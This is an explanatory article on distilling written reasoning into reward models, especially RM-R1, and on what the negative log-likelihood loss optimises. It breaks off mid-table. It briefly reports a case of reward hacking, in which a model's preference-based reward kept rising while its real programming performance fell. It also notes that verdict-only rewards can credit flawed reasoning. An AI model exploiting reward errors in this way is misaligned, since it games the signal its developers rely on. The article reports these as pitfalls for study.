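# Training language models to imitate written reasoning: the negative log-likelihood loss and what it optimises in a reward model

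## What are reasoning traces, distillation and reward models?

Reasoning distillation trains a language model on reasoning that another model, usually a stronger one, has written out in full. The trainer collects problems with the stronger model's worked answers, then adjusts the weaker model so that it assigns a higher probability to those answers, one small piece of text at a time. The adjustment reduces the negative log-likelihood, a standard loss function that falls as the probability of the given text rises. The method is best known from mathematics and programming. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, used it on a reward model, which judges the answers of other models. The loss trains the reward model to closely copy a whole written judgment, but the user only needs the choice at the end to be right.

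### The probability of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_M$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value makes the probabilities more even, and a value close to 0 puts nearly all of the probability on the top-scoring token. In a vocabulary of two tokens with scores 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, and 0.62 and 0.38 at temperature 4. To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next token's distribution.

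A whole text has a probability too, and it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ the text that follows it, and $\theta$ the parameters of the model, the numbers that training adjusts. In the notation of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, the formula is

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

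where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. If a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reply as a whole has probability 0.36. Long texts get minute probabilities even from a model that predicts them well: two hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about 7 in ten billion. That is no mark against the text, since the model has to spread its probability over an enormous number of possible texts. It is one reason why people who train these models work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

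### Traces, teachers and students

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. Many papers call it a rationale or a chain of thought. In a survey of the field, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the training target as $y = [r; a]$, a rationale $r$ followed by an answer $a$. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so an answer that comes last depends on the trace, at least in the sense that a different trace can lead to a different answer. The definition doesn't imply any stronger dependence. Yu and colleagues also write that training on such targets makes a model learn real problem-solving mechanics rather than surface correlations, but this is a hypothesis, and they list overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of the standard method.

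Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Here, the teacher writes the reasoning traces and the student learns to reproduce them. The 2015 thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* uses the term more broadly, for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one.

The earliest distillation did not use written reasoning. Rich Caruana and his collaborators compressed groups of models into single small ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, later trained a small network to match a large network's output probabilities, which they first evened out with a high temperature. They argued that even tiny probabilities carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. On handwritten digits, their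 small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network, which made 67. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended the method from single outputs to whole sentences. They ran a translation model over its training sentences, kept the best-scoring translation that a search could find, and trained a student model on that text as if it were the reference. Later work added written reasoning. For example, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for a rationale along with each label and trained much smaller T5 models on both. On one dataset of sentence pairs, a student with 220 million parameters did better with an eighth of the examples than ordinary fine-tuning did with all of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek then applied the idea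 to long traces on a large scale. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 804,745 examples, about 600,000 of which were reasoning problems.

Those examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The students had no further training by trial and error. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, while a model of the same family and size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error alone solved 47.0%. Results like this explain why distillation became a common first step, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the student learned from a much larger teacher whose own ability came from trial and error.

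In the 2015 version of distillation, the student got the teacher's full set of probabilities for every example, but in trace distillation it usually gets only text, often a single trace per problem, with no information about the other traces the teacher might have written. How much of the teacher's probability that text represents depends on the task. For German-to-English translation, Kim and Rush found that with the simplest search, the one sentence they kept held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Training on that sentence still worked well, and the student in their main experiment learned more from it than from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities.

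A second difference is that Hsieh and colleagues taught labels and rationales as separate tasks, using a prefix on the input to specify which one the model should produce. Their student could therefore answer without writing a rationale. In DeepSeek's data and in RM-R1, the trace and answer form one continuous string, so the student writes the trace every time and the same loss covers both.

### What a reward model is for

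Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. This training produces millions of answers, too many for people to read, so a reward model scores them instead. Reward models are also used after training in a method called best-of-N, where a model generates N answers to one question, the reward model ranks them, and the software returns the top one.

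A model trained with a reward model learns to produce whatever earns a high score, including outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Guo and colleagues found that the reward from their helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. In response, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, and they used no neural reward model for mathematics and code.

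Reward models are trained on preference records. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, each record has four parts, $(x, y_a, y_b, l)$: a prompt $x$, two responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a label $l \in \{a, b\}$ that names the preferred response. A person or a model has to supply the label. For its helpfulness model, DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge every pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled at random. It then averaged the four judgments and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. Such a label records which response one model tends to rate higher. The invented record below uses arithmetic, where the label can be checked against a fact.

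| Part | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $x$ | What is 17 × 6? |
| Response A | $y_a$ | 102 |
| Response B | $y_b$ | 112 |
| Label | $l$ | a |
| Trace in the target judgment | $r$ | 17 × 6 is 10 × 6 plus 7 × 6, so 60 + 42 = 102. Response A gives 102. Response B gives 112, which is 10 too high. |
| Verdict in the target judgment | $\hat{l}$ | A |

The first four rows are the preference record. The last two are the judgment $j$ that the student should learn to write, a trace of a few dozen tokens and then the verdict, the part that names the preferred response. RM-R1 puts the verdict between a pair of answer tags so that a program can find it. By the product rule, the student's probability for the whole judgment splits in two:

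$$p_\theta(j \mid x, y_a, y_b) = p_\theta(r \mid x, y_a, y_b)\; p_\theta(\hat{l} \mid x, y_a, y_b, r)$$

The first factor is the probability of this trace, and the second is the probability of the verdict given that trace. Someone who uses the reward model to rank answers cares whether $\hat{l}$ equals $l$, so a different trace that also ended in A would work just as well.

### Scalar, generative and reasoning reward models

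A scalar reward model maps a prompt and one response to a single number, with a higher number indicating a better response. For the record above, it might return 3.1 for response A and −1.4 for response B, so A would be preferred. Builders typically take a language model and give it an output that produces a score instead of a token, as DeepSeek did for its helpfulness model. This method is direct and often accurate, but it provides no reasons for the scores.

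A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, using the ordinary output of a language model. The judgment can be as short as one token. Zhang and colleagues follow each answer with a question about whether it is correct and train the model to reply Yes or No. The probability of Yes is the score used to rank answers. They also trained a version that writes a rationale before replying. When used, this version writes 32 rationales for the same answer, and the score is the average probability of Yes across them, which reduces the effect of an error in any one rationale.

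One of their examples shows how writing a rationale can change the score. A man pays $10 a month for one streaming service and adds two more that cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The solution being scored uses $10 as the full price of the pair, so it gets $8 after the discount instead of $16. The scalar model gave this solution 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with rationales calculated the correct $16, identified the error, and gave a score of 0.0015. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often rationales correct a score like this.

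Chen and colleagues introduced the term reasoning reward model for a generative reward model that writes a long, coherent trace before its verdict. Following its prompt, their model RM-R1 first sorts the question into one of two types. For mathematics, code and other multi-step problems, it solves the problem itself and then compares both responses with its solution. For conversation and safety questions, it writes a list of grading criteria, assigns and justifies a weight for each, and evaluates the responses against the list. For the multiplication record, it would use the first method and write a much longer version of the trace in the table.

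There is no sharp line between generative and reasoning reward models. Zhang and colleagues' model, which writes rationales, predates the term "reasoning reward model" but seems to meet much of the definition. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two types by the length and quality of their reasoning, not by architecture. In their account, an ordinary instruction-tuned model becomes a generative reward model through prompting alone, and becomes a reasoning reward model after training on traces from a stronger model.

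After distillation, RM-R1 is trained with a procedure that *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The student writes its own answers, an automatic check scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that pass. In RM-R1 the check returns +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, so in the multiplication example a judgment full of arithmetic errors still gets +1 as long as it ends in A. In other applications the check can be wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a noisy signal with two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones.

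## How are the reasoning traces written and selected?

A preference record contains a prompt, two responses and a label, but no reasoning. Developers therefore need to add a reasoning trace to each record before distillation, and they usually generate the traces with a strong language model. They also have to decide what information to give that model and which traces to keep. These decisions matter because the student learns to reproduce every trace in the training set, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

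### The RM-R1 recipe

Chen and colleagues assembled about 72,000 preference pairs. Two thirds involve mathematics, code or other multi-step problems, a quarter are conversation, and the rest are about safety. Most of the pairs come from a public collection, Skywork Reward Preference 80K, but they first removed about 30% of it. In that part, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a chat turn, and the preferred responses did not. A student could have found the preferred response by looking for the marker, without reading either answer.

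They used about 8,700 pairs, or 12%, for distillation and some 64,000 for the later reinforcement learning. The appendix to their paper explains how they got a trace for each of the 8,700:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, reads the prompt and both responses and writes a trace that ends in a verdict.
2. The researchers compare the verdict with the label. About 25% of the traces reach the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder conversation tasks.
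3. For each of these failures, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 receives the original prompt, the wrong trace and the correct answer, and writes a corrected trace that agrees with that answer.
4. The researchers join each trace $r$ and its label $l$ into one target string, $y_{\text{trace}} = r \oplus l$, where $\oplus$ means that the second text follows directly on the first.

In the multiplication example, if Claude had calculated 17 × 6 as 112 and chosen response B, o3 would have received that calculation and the correct choice, A, and written a new trace ending in A. If the researchers kept every pair, the set contains roughly 6,500 traces from Claude and 2,200 from o3. Chen and colleagues used Claude first and o3 second after looking at samples, in which Claude did well on easier tasks and accounted for safety, while o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

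The main text of the paper instead says that the researchers ask a model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to justify why the labelled response is preferred. Every trace would then be label-conditioned, meaning that the model knew the label and argued for it. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Chen and colleagues list only three steps (sample the pairs, generate a trace for each, build the dataset) and leave out the correction. The appendix is probably more accurate, because a model that knew the label would hardly pick the wrong response a quarter of the time. If so, the model wrote about three quarters of the traces while judging the responses without the label, and about a quarter are label-conditioned.

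The prompt sets the layout of every trace, and RM-R1 follows the same layout. Each trace begins with the task type, followed by the writer's own solution or a weighted list of criteria, then an evaluation of the two responses, and then the verdict. In the evaluation, tags around each quotation or paraphrase show which response it comes from. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the finished RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%, then chose the response it had judged more accurate. The student learns this layout during distillation. Chen and colleagues found that adding a reward for correct formatting in the reinforcement learning stage hardly changed performance, which they attribute to the distilled models having already learned the format.

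### Keeping traces with the right verdict

A simpler method, called rejection sampling, would stop after the second step and discard every trace with a wrong verdict. It is standard in reasoning distillation. The writer produces one or more traces per problem without help, and a program keeps those whose final answer is correct.

The filter works much better for tasks with many possible answers. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess passes about once in a thousand tries. When the task is to choose between two responses, a guess passes half the time. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their generative verifiers, which answer Yes or No, and found that the rationales that passed the filter were still often poor.

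A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the writer knows the right verdict for a share $s$ of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Its accuracy is then $s + (1-s)/2$, and the share of lucky guesses among the traces that pass is

$$\frac{(1-s)/2}{s + (1-s)/2} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

Claude's accuracy of about 75% would correspond to $s = 0.5$, so a third of the traces that passed would have done so by luck. This assumes that a judge guesses at random on the difficult pairs, which real judges don't do. A judge often fooled by persuasive but wrong responses would be wrong on more than half of those pairs, so fewer bad traces would pass. The one-third figure is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for RM-R1, but it shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning when there are only two options.

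Rejection sampling also loses the problems that the writer can't solve. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 64 times on each AIME 2025 problem, and it failed every attempt on about 13% of them. With the filter alone and one trace per pair, Chen and colleagues would have lost about a quarter of their pairs, mostly harder conversation tasks.

### Showing the writer a reference solution

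Zhang and colleagues got better rationales by adding a reference solution to the prompt. For school mathematics problems, they gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro the problem, the solution to be checked and the reference, which could be any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer. Gemini could then compare the two solutions line by line and more easily identify the step where the checked one went wrong. The researchers kept only the rationales with a correct verdict and removed the reference solution from the input before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model wouldn't have one when checking new solutions.

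A writer given a reference solution instead of a label still has to work out the verdict by checking whether the response agrees with the reference. In mathematics, a quick comparison of the final answers is usually enough. The method also needs problems with a definite solution, because a request for advice or a poem has many good answers, and a response can differ from the reference without being worse.

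Hiding the reference during training gives the student the same kind of input it will have in use, but the rationale still depends on the reference. In one sample output, the student writes an expected version of a step and compares it with the step under review. The student has to work out that version itself, although the teacher could copy it from its prompt.

### Telling the writer the answer

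Label-conditioned traces go back to STaR (Zelikman, Wu, Mu and Goodman, 2022). The researchers had a model write solutions to a set of problems, fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the correct answer, and repeated the cycle. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it, a step they called rationalisation. They left the hint out of the training example, so the model learned to produce the reasoning without it. The correction step in RM-R1 is similar, except that a different model writes the new trace and is given the failed one.

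Giving the writer the correct answer yields a trace for almost every problem, including the hard ones. However, the writer can then argue towards the answer without deriving it, and a filter on the final answer can't detect this because the answer is correct either way.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces whose writer saw the correct answer and was asked to reach it with traces whose writer saw only the problem. Both sets passed the same check on the final answer, and the fine-tuning recipe was the same. Students trained on the answer-conditioned traces did sharply worse. Rationalised traces typically stated the answer near the start. This tendency could be measured before any fine-tuning, and it predicted how much worse the students did across eight models from four families. The paper attributes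 most of the harm to rationalised traces, based on an experiment within a single answer-conditioned set. That experiment found a gap of 16.9 percentage points over three training runs, after subtracting the changes common to both groups.

In a further test, *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a wrong one for 44 science questions and 40 biology questions, and counted how often the teacher's trace ended in the planted answer. This happened four to five times as often as with a comparison teacher whose prompt had no place for an answer. The comparison teacher could match the planted answer only by making its own mistake, so the ratio shows that the planted answer steers the trace, but not which teacher reasons better. The student results are more informative. Students of the teacher that saw the answers gained 2.0 points in science and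 0.3 in mathematics, while students of the comparison teacher gained 9.9 and 8.1. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities on the students' own text rather than from finished traces, so the numbers may not carry over to the recipe in RM-R1.

### Removing the shortcuts

The crudest remedy is to delete the phrases that reveal the writer was given the answer. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) uses a teacher model with 8 billion parameters that is given the correct diagnosis. A text filter then deletes every phrase of the form "ground truth is X" from the traces before one of two student models trains on them. The teacher still wrote the rest of the reasoning with the diagnosis in its input.

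*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) changes the loss instead. It starts with 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with human-written solutions. The same model received each solution in its prompt and rewrote it as a detailed trace. A second copy then trained on the traces without seeing the solutions. The prompt told the first copy to derive everything from scratch and never mention the solution, but some traces still forced a derivation to reach a result taken from it. The standard negative log-likelihood loss gives these steps the same weight as the valid ones.

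To discourage them, Mendes and colleagues set up a version of the model that is especially likely to take shortcuts. Its prompt contains only the final answer and a bare list of numbers from the human solution, with all the reasoning removed. At each position in a trace, the loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{list}})$$

Here $p_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities for the next token, $p_{\text{full}}$ gives the original model's probabilities when it is shown the whole solution, and $p_{\text{list}}$ gives the original model's probabilities when it is shown only the list. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Minimising the loss moves the student towards $p_{\text{full}}$ and, more weakly, away from $p_{\text{list}}$,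 which reflects reasoning that takes shortcuts. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1.

The method mostly raised the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. With 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 2025, and from 41.0% to 46.0% on the harder BeyondAIME. With a single attempt, the share fell from 9.8% to 8.8% on AIME and barely changed on BeyondAIME. The result is therefore of limited use to builders of reward models, who need a single judgment to be correct as often as possible. If a model made 128 attempts at a choice between two answers, at least one would nearly always be right.

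The separate effect of the second term also looks small. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 problems, training with the first term alone reached 44.0% and the full loss 46.0%, a difference of two problems. Ordinary NLL training gave the best results on the training problems but worse results than the contrastive loss on new ones, as you would expect if the student had memorised shortcuts. Mendes and colleagues also tried STaR's rationalisation, with only the numerical answer as a hint, and it left the model worse than before training. They suggest that it works on easy problems but fails on hard ones, where the model can't write a valid derivation even when given the answer.

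HEAL keeps the ordinary loss and changes how the model writing the traces gets hints. Zhang, Yan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt 919 AIME problems 30 times each. When fewer than 15 attempts at a problem were correct, the model made another 30 with the answer in the prompt. For problems with at most one correct attempt, the researchers also repaired some of the failed traces. They cut each of these just before the step in its first third where the model's uncertainty about its next tokens rose most sharply, then asked the model to continue from there with the answer in view. The model therefore wrote the opening of each repaired trace without help.

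A filter then scored each step of the traces written with hints:

$$R_t = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t)}{\mathrm{NLL}(a) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the perplexity of step $s_t$, which measures how unexpected its tokens are given the text before them. The denominator is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer $a$ after that step, plus a small constant of 0.01. A high ratio means that an unexpected step has made the answer almost certain, as happens when a writer states the answer it was given. The researchers ignored the last two steps of each trace, where stating the answer is normal, then ranked the traces by their highest ratio and dropped the 20% with the highest values.

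They then had another model, GPT-5.4, grade the reasoning in 30 traces from each stage:

| Traces | Valid | Minor gap | Invalid | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 25 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer in the prompt, before filtering | 21 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer in the prompt, after filtering | 25 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired, before filtering | 17 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Repaired, after filtering | 23 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
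| Removed by the filter | 8 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

With samples this small, the changes between "before" and "after" could be partly chance. The difference in the last row is clearer, as 17 of the 30 removed traces were invalid or relied on a shortcut, far more than in any other group. The filter also wasted the other 13, which were acceptable.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 58.9% over five tests when trained on the whole set, compared with 51.1% for rejection sampling with the same number of attempts and 43.7% for STaR. Part of the gain comes from training on easy problems before hard ones. Without the filter, the average was 54.2%, still above the 51.7% of a baseline that also trained in stages but had no hints.

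Answer-conditioned traces helped in HEAL, even unfiltered, but did clear harm in the controlled comparison with answer-blind traces. This is probably because the controlled comparison replaced sound traces with rationalised ones, while HEAL added traces for problems that would otherwise have had few or none. The added traces made up just under 40% of HEAL's training set. RM-R1 is closer to HEAL, since it uses label-conditioned traces only where Claude had failed. However, it has no filter for shortcuts, and o3 sees the answer from the beginning when it rewrites a trace. Chen and colleagues' ablations vary the training stages and the prompt, but don't compare the traces from Claude with those from o3. Nearly all the evidence on shortcuts also comes from problems with a checkable answer, so it doesn't establish what label-conditioned traces teach a model that judges conversations.

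### Length, completeness and style

Reasoning models write long traces full of repeated checks and abandoned attempts. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested whether a student model needs the whole trace. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and trained students on full traces, only the beginning, only the end, or both ends with the middle removed. In their main experiments, removing the middle cut about 20% of the dataset's tokens. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500.

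| Student | Full trace | Beginning | End | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Cutting the middle of each trace raised the average by 1.1 to 1.7 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more solved problem adds about 1.1 points to the average, and the safest conclusion is that the cut did no harm. Cutting the beginning did the most harm for every student. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the middle is mostly repetition and that a student can fill the gap from its existing knowledge. The result may not apply to judgments in RM-R1's layout, where the middle compares the two responses and very little of it is abandoned attempts.

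Human solutions skip steps that a reader is supposed to fill in, and Mendes and colleagues found that training directly on them made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Versions expanded to fill in those steps were on average four times as long and were in the model's own style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of completeness from that of a familiar style.

For reasoning models such as Qwen3, the researchers added a step to match the student's style more closely. The student proposes each token, which is kept if the version shown the solution gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, that version supplies its own token. Without this procedure, the traces often referred to the solution despite instructions not to, and contained fewer of the self-corrections that reasoning models normally make.

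In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of reasoning style while holding the questions and answers fixed. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning and answers from Anthropic's model Fable 5. Another copy trained on the same questions and answers, but with reasoning from a generator that had learned to write like the Qwen family. The second copy scored higher on two programming tests, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+. Wang suspects that student models learn more easily from a familiar style.

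The HumanEval+ result is fragile because each condition had one training run, and the score of the student with the original reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and then rose to 64.6% during training. At one checkpoint that student was ten points ahead of the other. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints. But the generator changed more than the style, since it could see the answer when it wrote its traces and a second model had trained it to make them pass as genuine. If familiarity does matter, RM-R1 may have lost some performance by training Qwen students on traces from Claude and o3.

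## What does the negative log-likelihood loss compute?

Training can start once every preference record has a trace and a verdict. The student computes the probability of each token in this target text, and the loss combines these probabilities into one number, which training then reduces. For a prompt $x$ and a target $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

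The negative log-likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives the whole target. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and it has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues sum it over all their distillation examples.

### Teacher forcing and a four-token example

For each term in the sum, the student predicts the next token from the teacher's preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. At this stage, the student receives the whole target and predicts the token at every position in a single pass, without writing any text of its own.

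The sum normally covers only the target. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning reward model for 72 languages this way. The prompt contains the task, the responses and the grading rubric, and the student predicts only the trace, a short explanation and the score. If the loss also covered the prompt, a reward model would learn to write the responses it is supposed to judge, including the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues train their verifier to write solutions too, but they use separate examples that contain only correct solutions and have their own weight in the loss.

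Suppose the trace for 17 × 6 includes the words "so 60 plus 42", but the student assigns a higher probability to "+" than to "plus" after "so 60". The probabilities below are invented.

| Target token | Probability $p$ | Loss $-\log p$ | Push $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| plus | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |
| 42 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.2 |
| Whole phrase | 0.036 | 3.324 | |

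The four losses add up to 3.324 nats, which is minus the logarithm of 0.036. More than two thirds of the total comes from "plus", although the word makes no difference to the arithmetic.

### What one update changes

The last column of the table comes from the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each score. At temperature 1, the softmax formula gives the loss at one position as

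$$\ell_t = -z_{y_t} + \log \sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(z_k)$$

Differentiating with respect to the score $z_i$ of any token $i$ in the vocabulary gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the vector of predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" vector that marks the target. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction. The target's score rises in proportion to $1 - p$, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability.

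Suppose the target token is "plus", and the student gives it a probability of 0.10, the plus sign 0.85, and all other tokens, treated as a single option, 0.05. A gradient descent step of size 1 on the scores would add 0.9 to the score of "plus" and subtract 0.85 from the score of the plus sign. The probability of "plus" would rise from 0.10 to 0.37, and the probability of the plus sign would fall from 0.85 to 0.55.

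Real training combines the gradients from a batch of traces and changes the scores indirectly, by updating the model's parameters. Every position uses the same parameters, so an update that makes "plus" more likely here probably makes it more likely in other sums too. The push on a target token's score cannot exceed 1. A target token with a probability of 0.001 therefore has three times the loss of one with a probability of 0.1, but only a slightly larger push (0.999 compared with 0.9).

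### The teacher's entropy and the gap to the student

A teacher could have written many different traces for the same prompt. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that it writes $y$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y q \log q$ splits the expected loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy } H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)}$$

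The entropy measures how varied the teacher's writing is. The student cannot change it, so training can only reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, at best to zero. Suppose that for a single token the teacher writes the plus sign 60% of the time and "plus" 40%, while the student's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The expected loss is 0.984 nats, of which 0.311 is the divergence and 0.673 is the teacher's entropy, which would remain even if the student matched the teacher's probabilities exactly.

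In RM-R1, $q$ describes the whole procedure that produced the traces. For the roughly a quarter of pairs that o3 corrected, the student therefore has to match traces written with access to the label.

The divergence is asymmetric, rising far more when the student misses something the teacher writes than when it adds something the teacher doesn't. If the teacher writes some phrase 20% of the time and the student gives it a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 2.26 nats, even if the student is otherwise accurate. If the student instead puts 20% of its probability on text the teacher never writes, and divides the rest in the teacher's proportions, the divergence is 0.22 nats. The loss therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write.

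A student with enough capacity can minimise the loss by copying the teacher's distribution, but a student that is too small can't copy it exactly. For example, a teacher might solve 17 × 6 as "60 + 42" half of the time and as "120 − 18" the other half. If the student is so limited that its second choice can't depend on its first, it reaches its lowest loss by giving the two options even odds at each step. It then writes "60 − 18" or "120 + 42", which are both wrong, in half of its answers. A student that always wrote "60 + 42" would always be right, but its loss would be infinite because it gives no probability to the other method.

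Swapping the two distributions gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, which would favour the student that keeps to one method. Mendes and colleagues used this direction in their loss to discourage shortcuts. The example is exaggerated, because real language models can easily condition on whether they wrote 60 or 120. But the same compromise can appear wherever a trace depends on something the student can't represent.

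### One trace or all the probabilities

The identity above averages over every trace the teacher might write, but the RM-R1 data has only one trace per pair. If the teacher sampled that trace freely, the loss on it is an unbiased but noisy estimate of that average. If the trainer had the teacher's full probabilities, it could use them in place of the one-hot vector, which would make the gradient $p_i - q_i$ and remove some of the noise.

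In the example where the teacher gives "plus" a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, training on the teacher's full probabilities would push "plus" up by 0.3 every time. Training on sampled text pushes it up by 0.9 in 40% of cases and down by 0.1 in the other 60%. This also averages 0.3, but the student needs many examples before the average becomes clear.

With only one trace per prompt, a student can also push the loss below the teacher's entropy by memorising the traces, because the data contains no alternative traces for the same prompt. Similar choices recur across thousands of prompts, which preserves the teacher's variety. The teacher's full next-token probabilities would help, but only one token at a time. They show which other tokens could have come next at each point in the trace, but not how the teacher would have continued after them.

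Matching the teacher model's full probabilities is often impractical. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it requires 150,000 numbers per position, while a trace requires only one token. The teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens. Training on plain text works with any teacher, including closed models such as Claude and o3.

### How long traces gain weight

Chen and colleagues sum the loss over all tokens of all examples. Anugraha and colleagues do the same, then divide by the number of examples. Dividing by a fixed number scales the gradient but doesn't change the relative weight of the tokens, so a trace counts in proportion to its length under both formulas. If one trace has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, the longer one supplies 91% of the terms.

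If one trace is ten times as long as another, averaging the loss within each trace first gives both traces the same weight, so each token of the short trace counts ten times as much as a token of the long one. Summing over tokens gives more weight to problems on which the teacher wrote more, while averaging gives less weight to each step of a long argument. Within a single judgment, the verdict is a few tokens at the end of a long trace, so it carries little of the total weight.

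### Weighting tokens by their probability

The standard loss pushes the student hardest on the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for this kind of training) that this can do harm because the loss treats all unlikely tokens alike. An unlikely token may contain something the student needs to learn, or it may be an error, a formatting habit or one of several equally good wordings.

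Many recent methods multiply each token's loss by a weight $w_t$, which stays constant during the update. Standard training sets every weight to 1. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set the weight to the token's probability under the model. They derived this method, called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), by interpreting the gradient as a form of reinforcement learning. DFT gives less weight to tokens the model predicts badly, which is the opposite of an older rule called focal loss. The table shows the push on the four target tokens under several rules.

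| Rule | Weight | so (0.9) | 60 (0.5) | plus (0.1) | 42 (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
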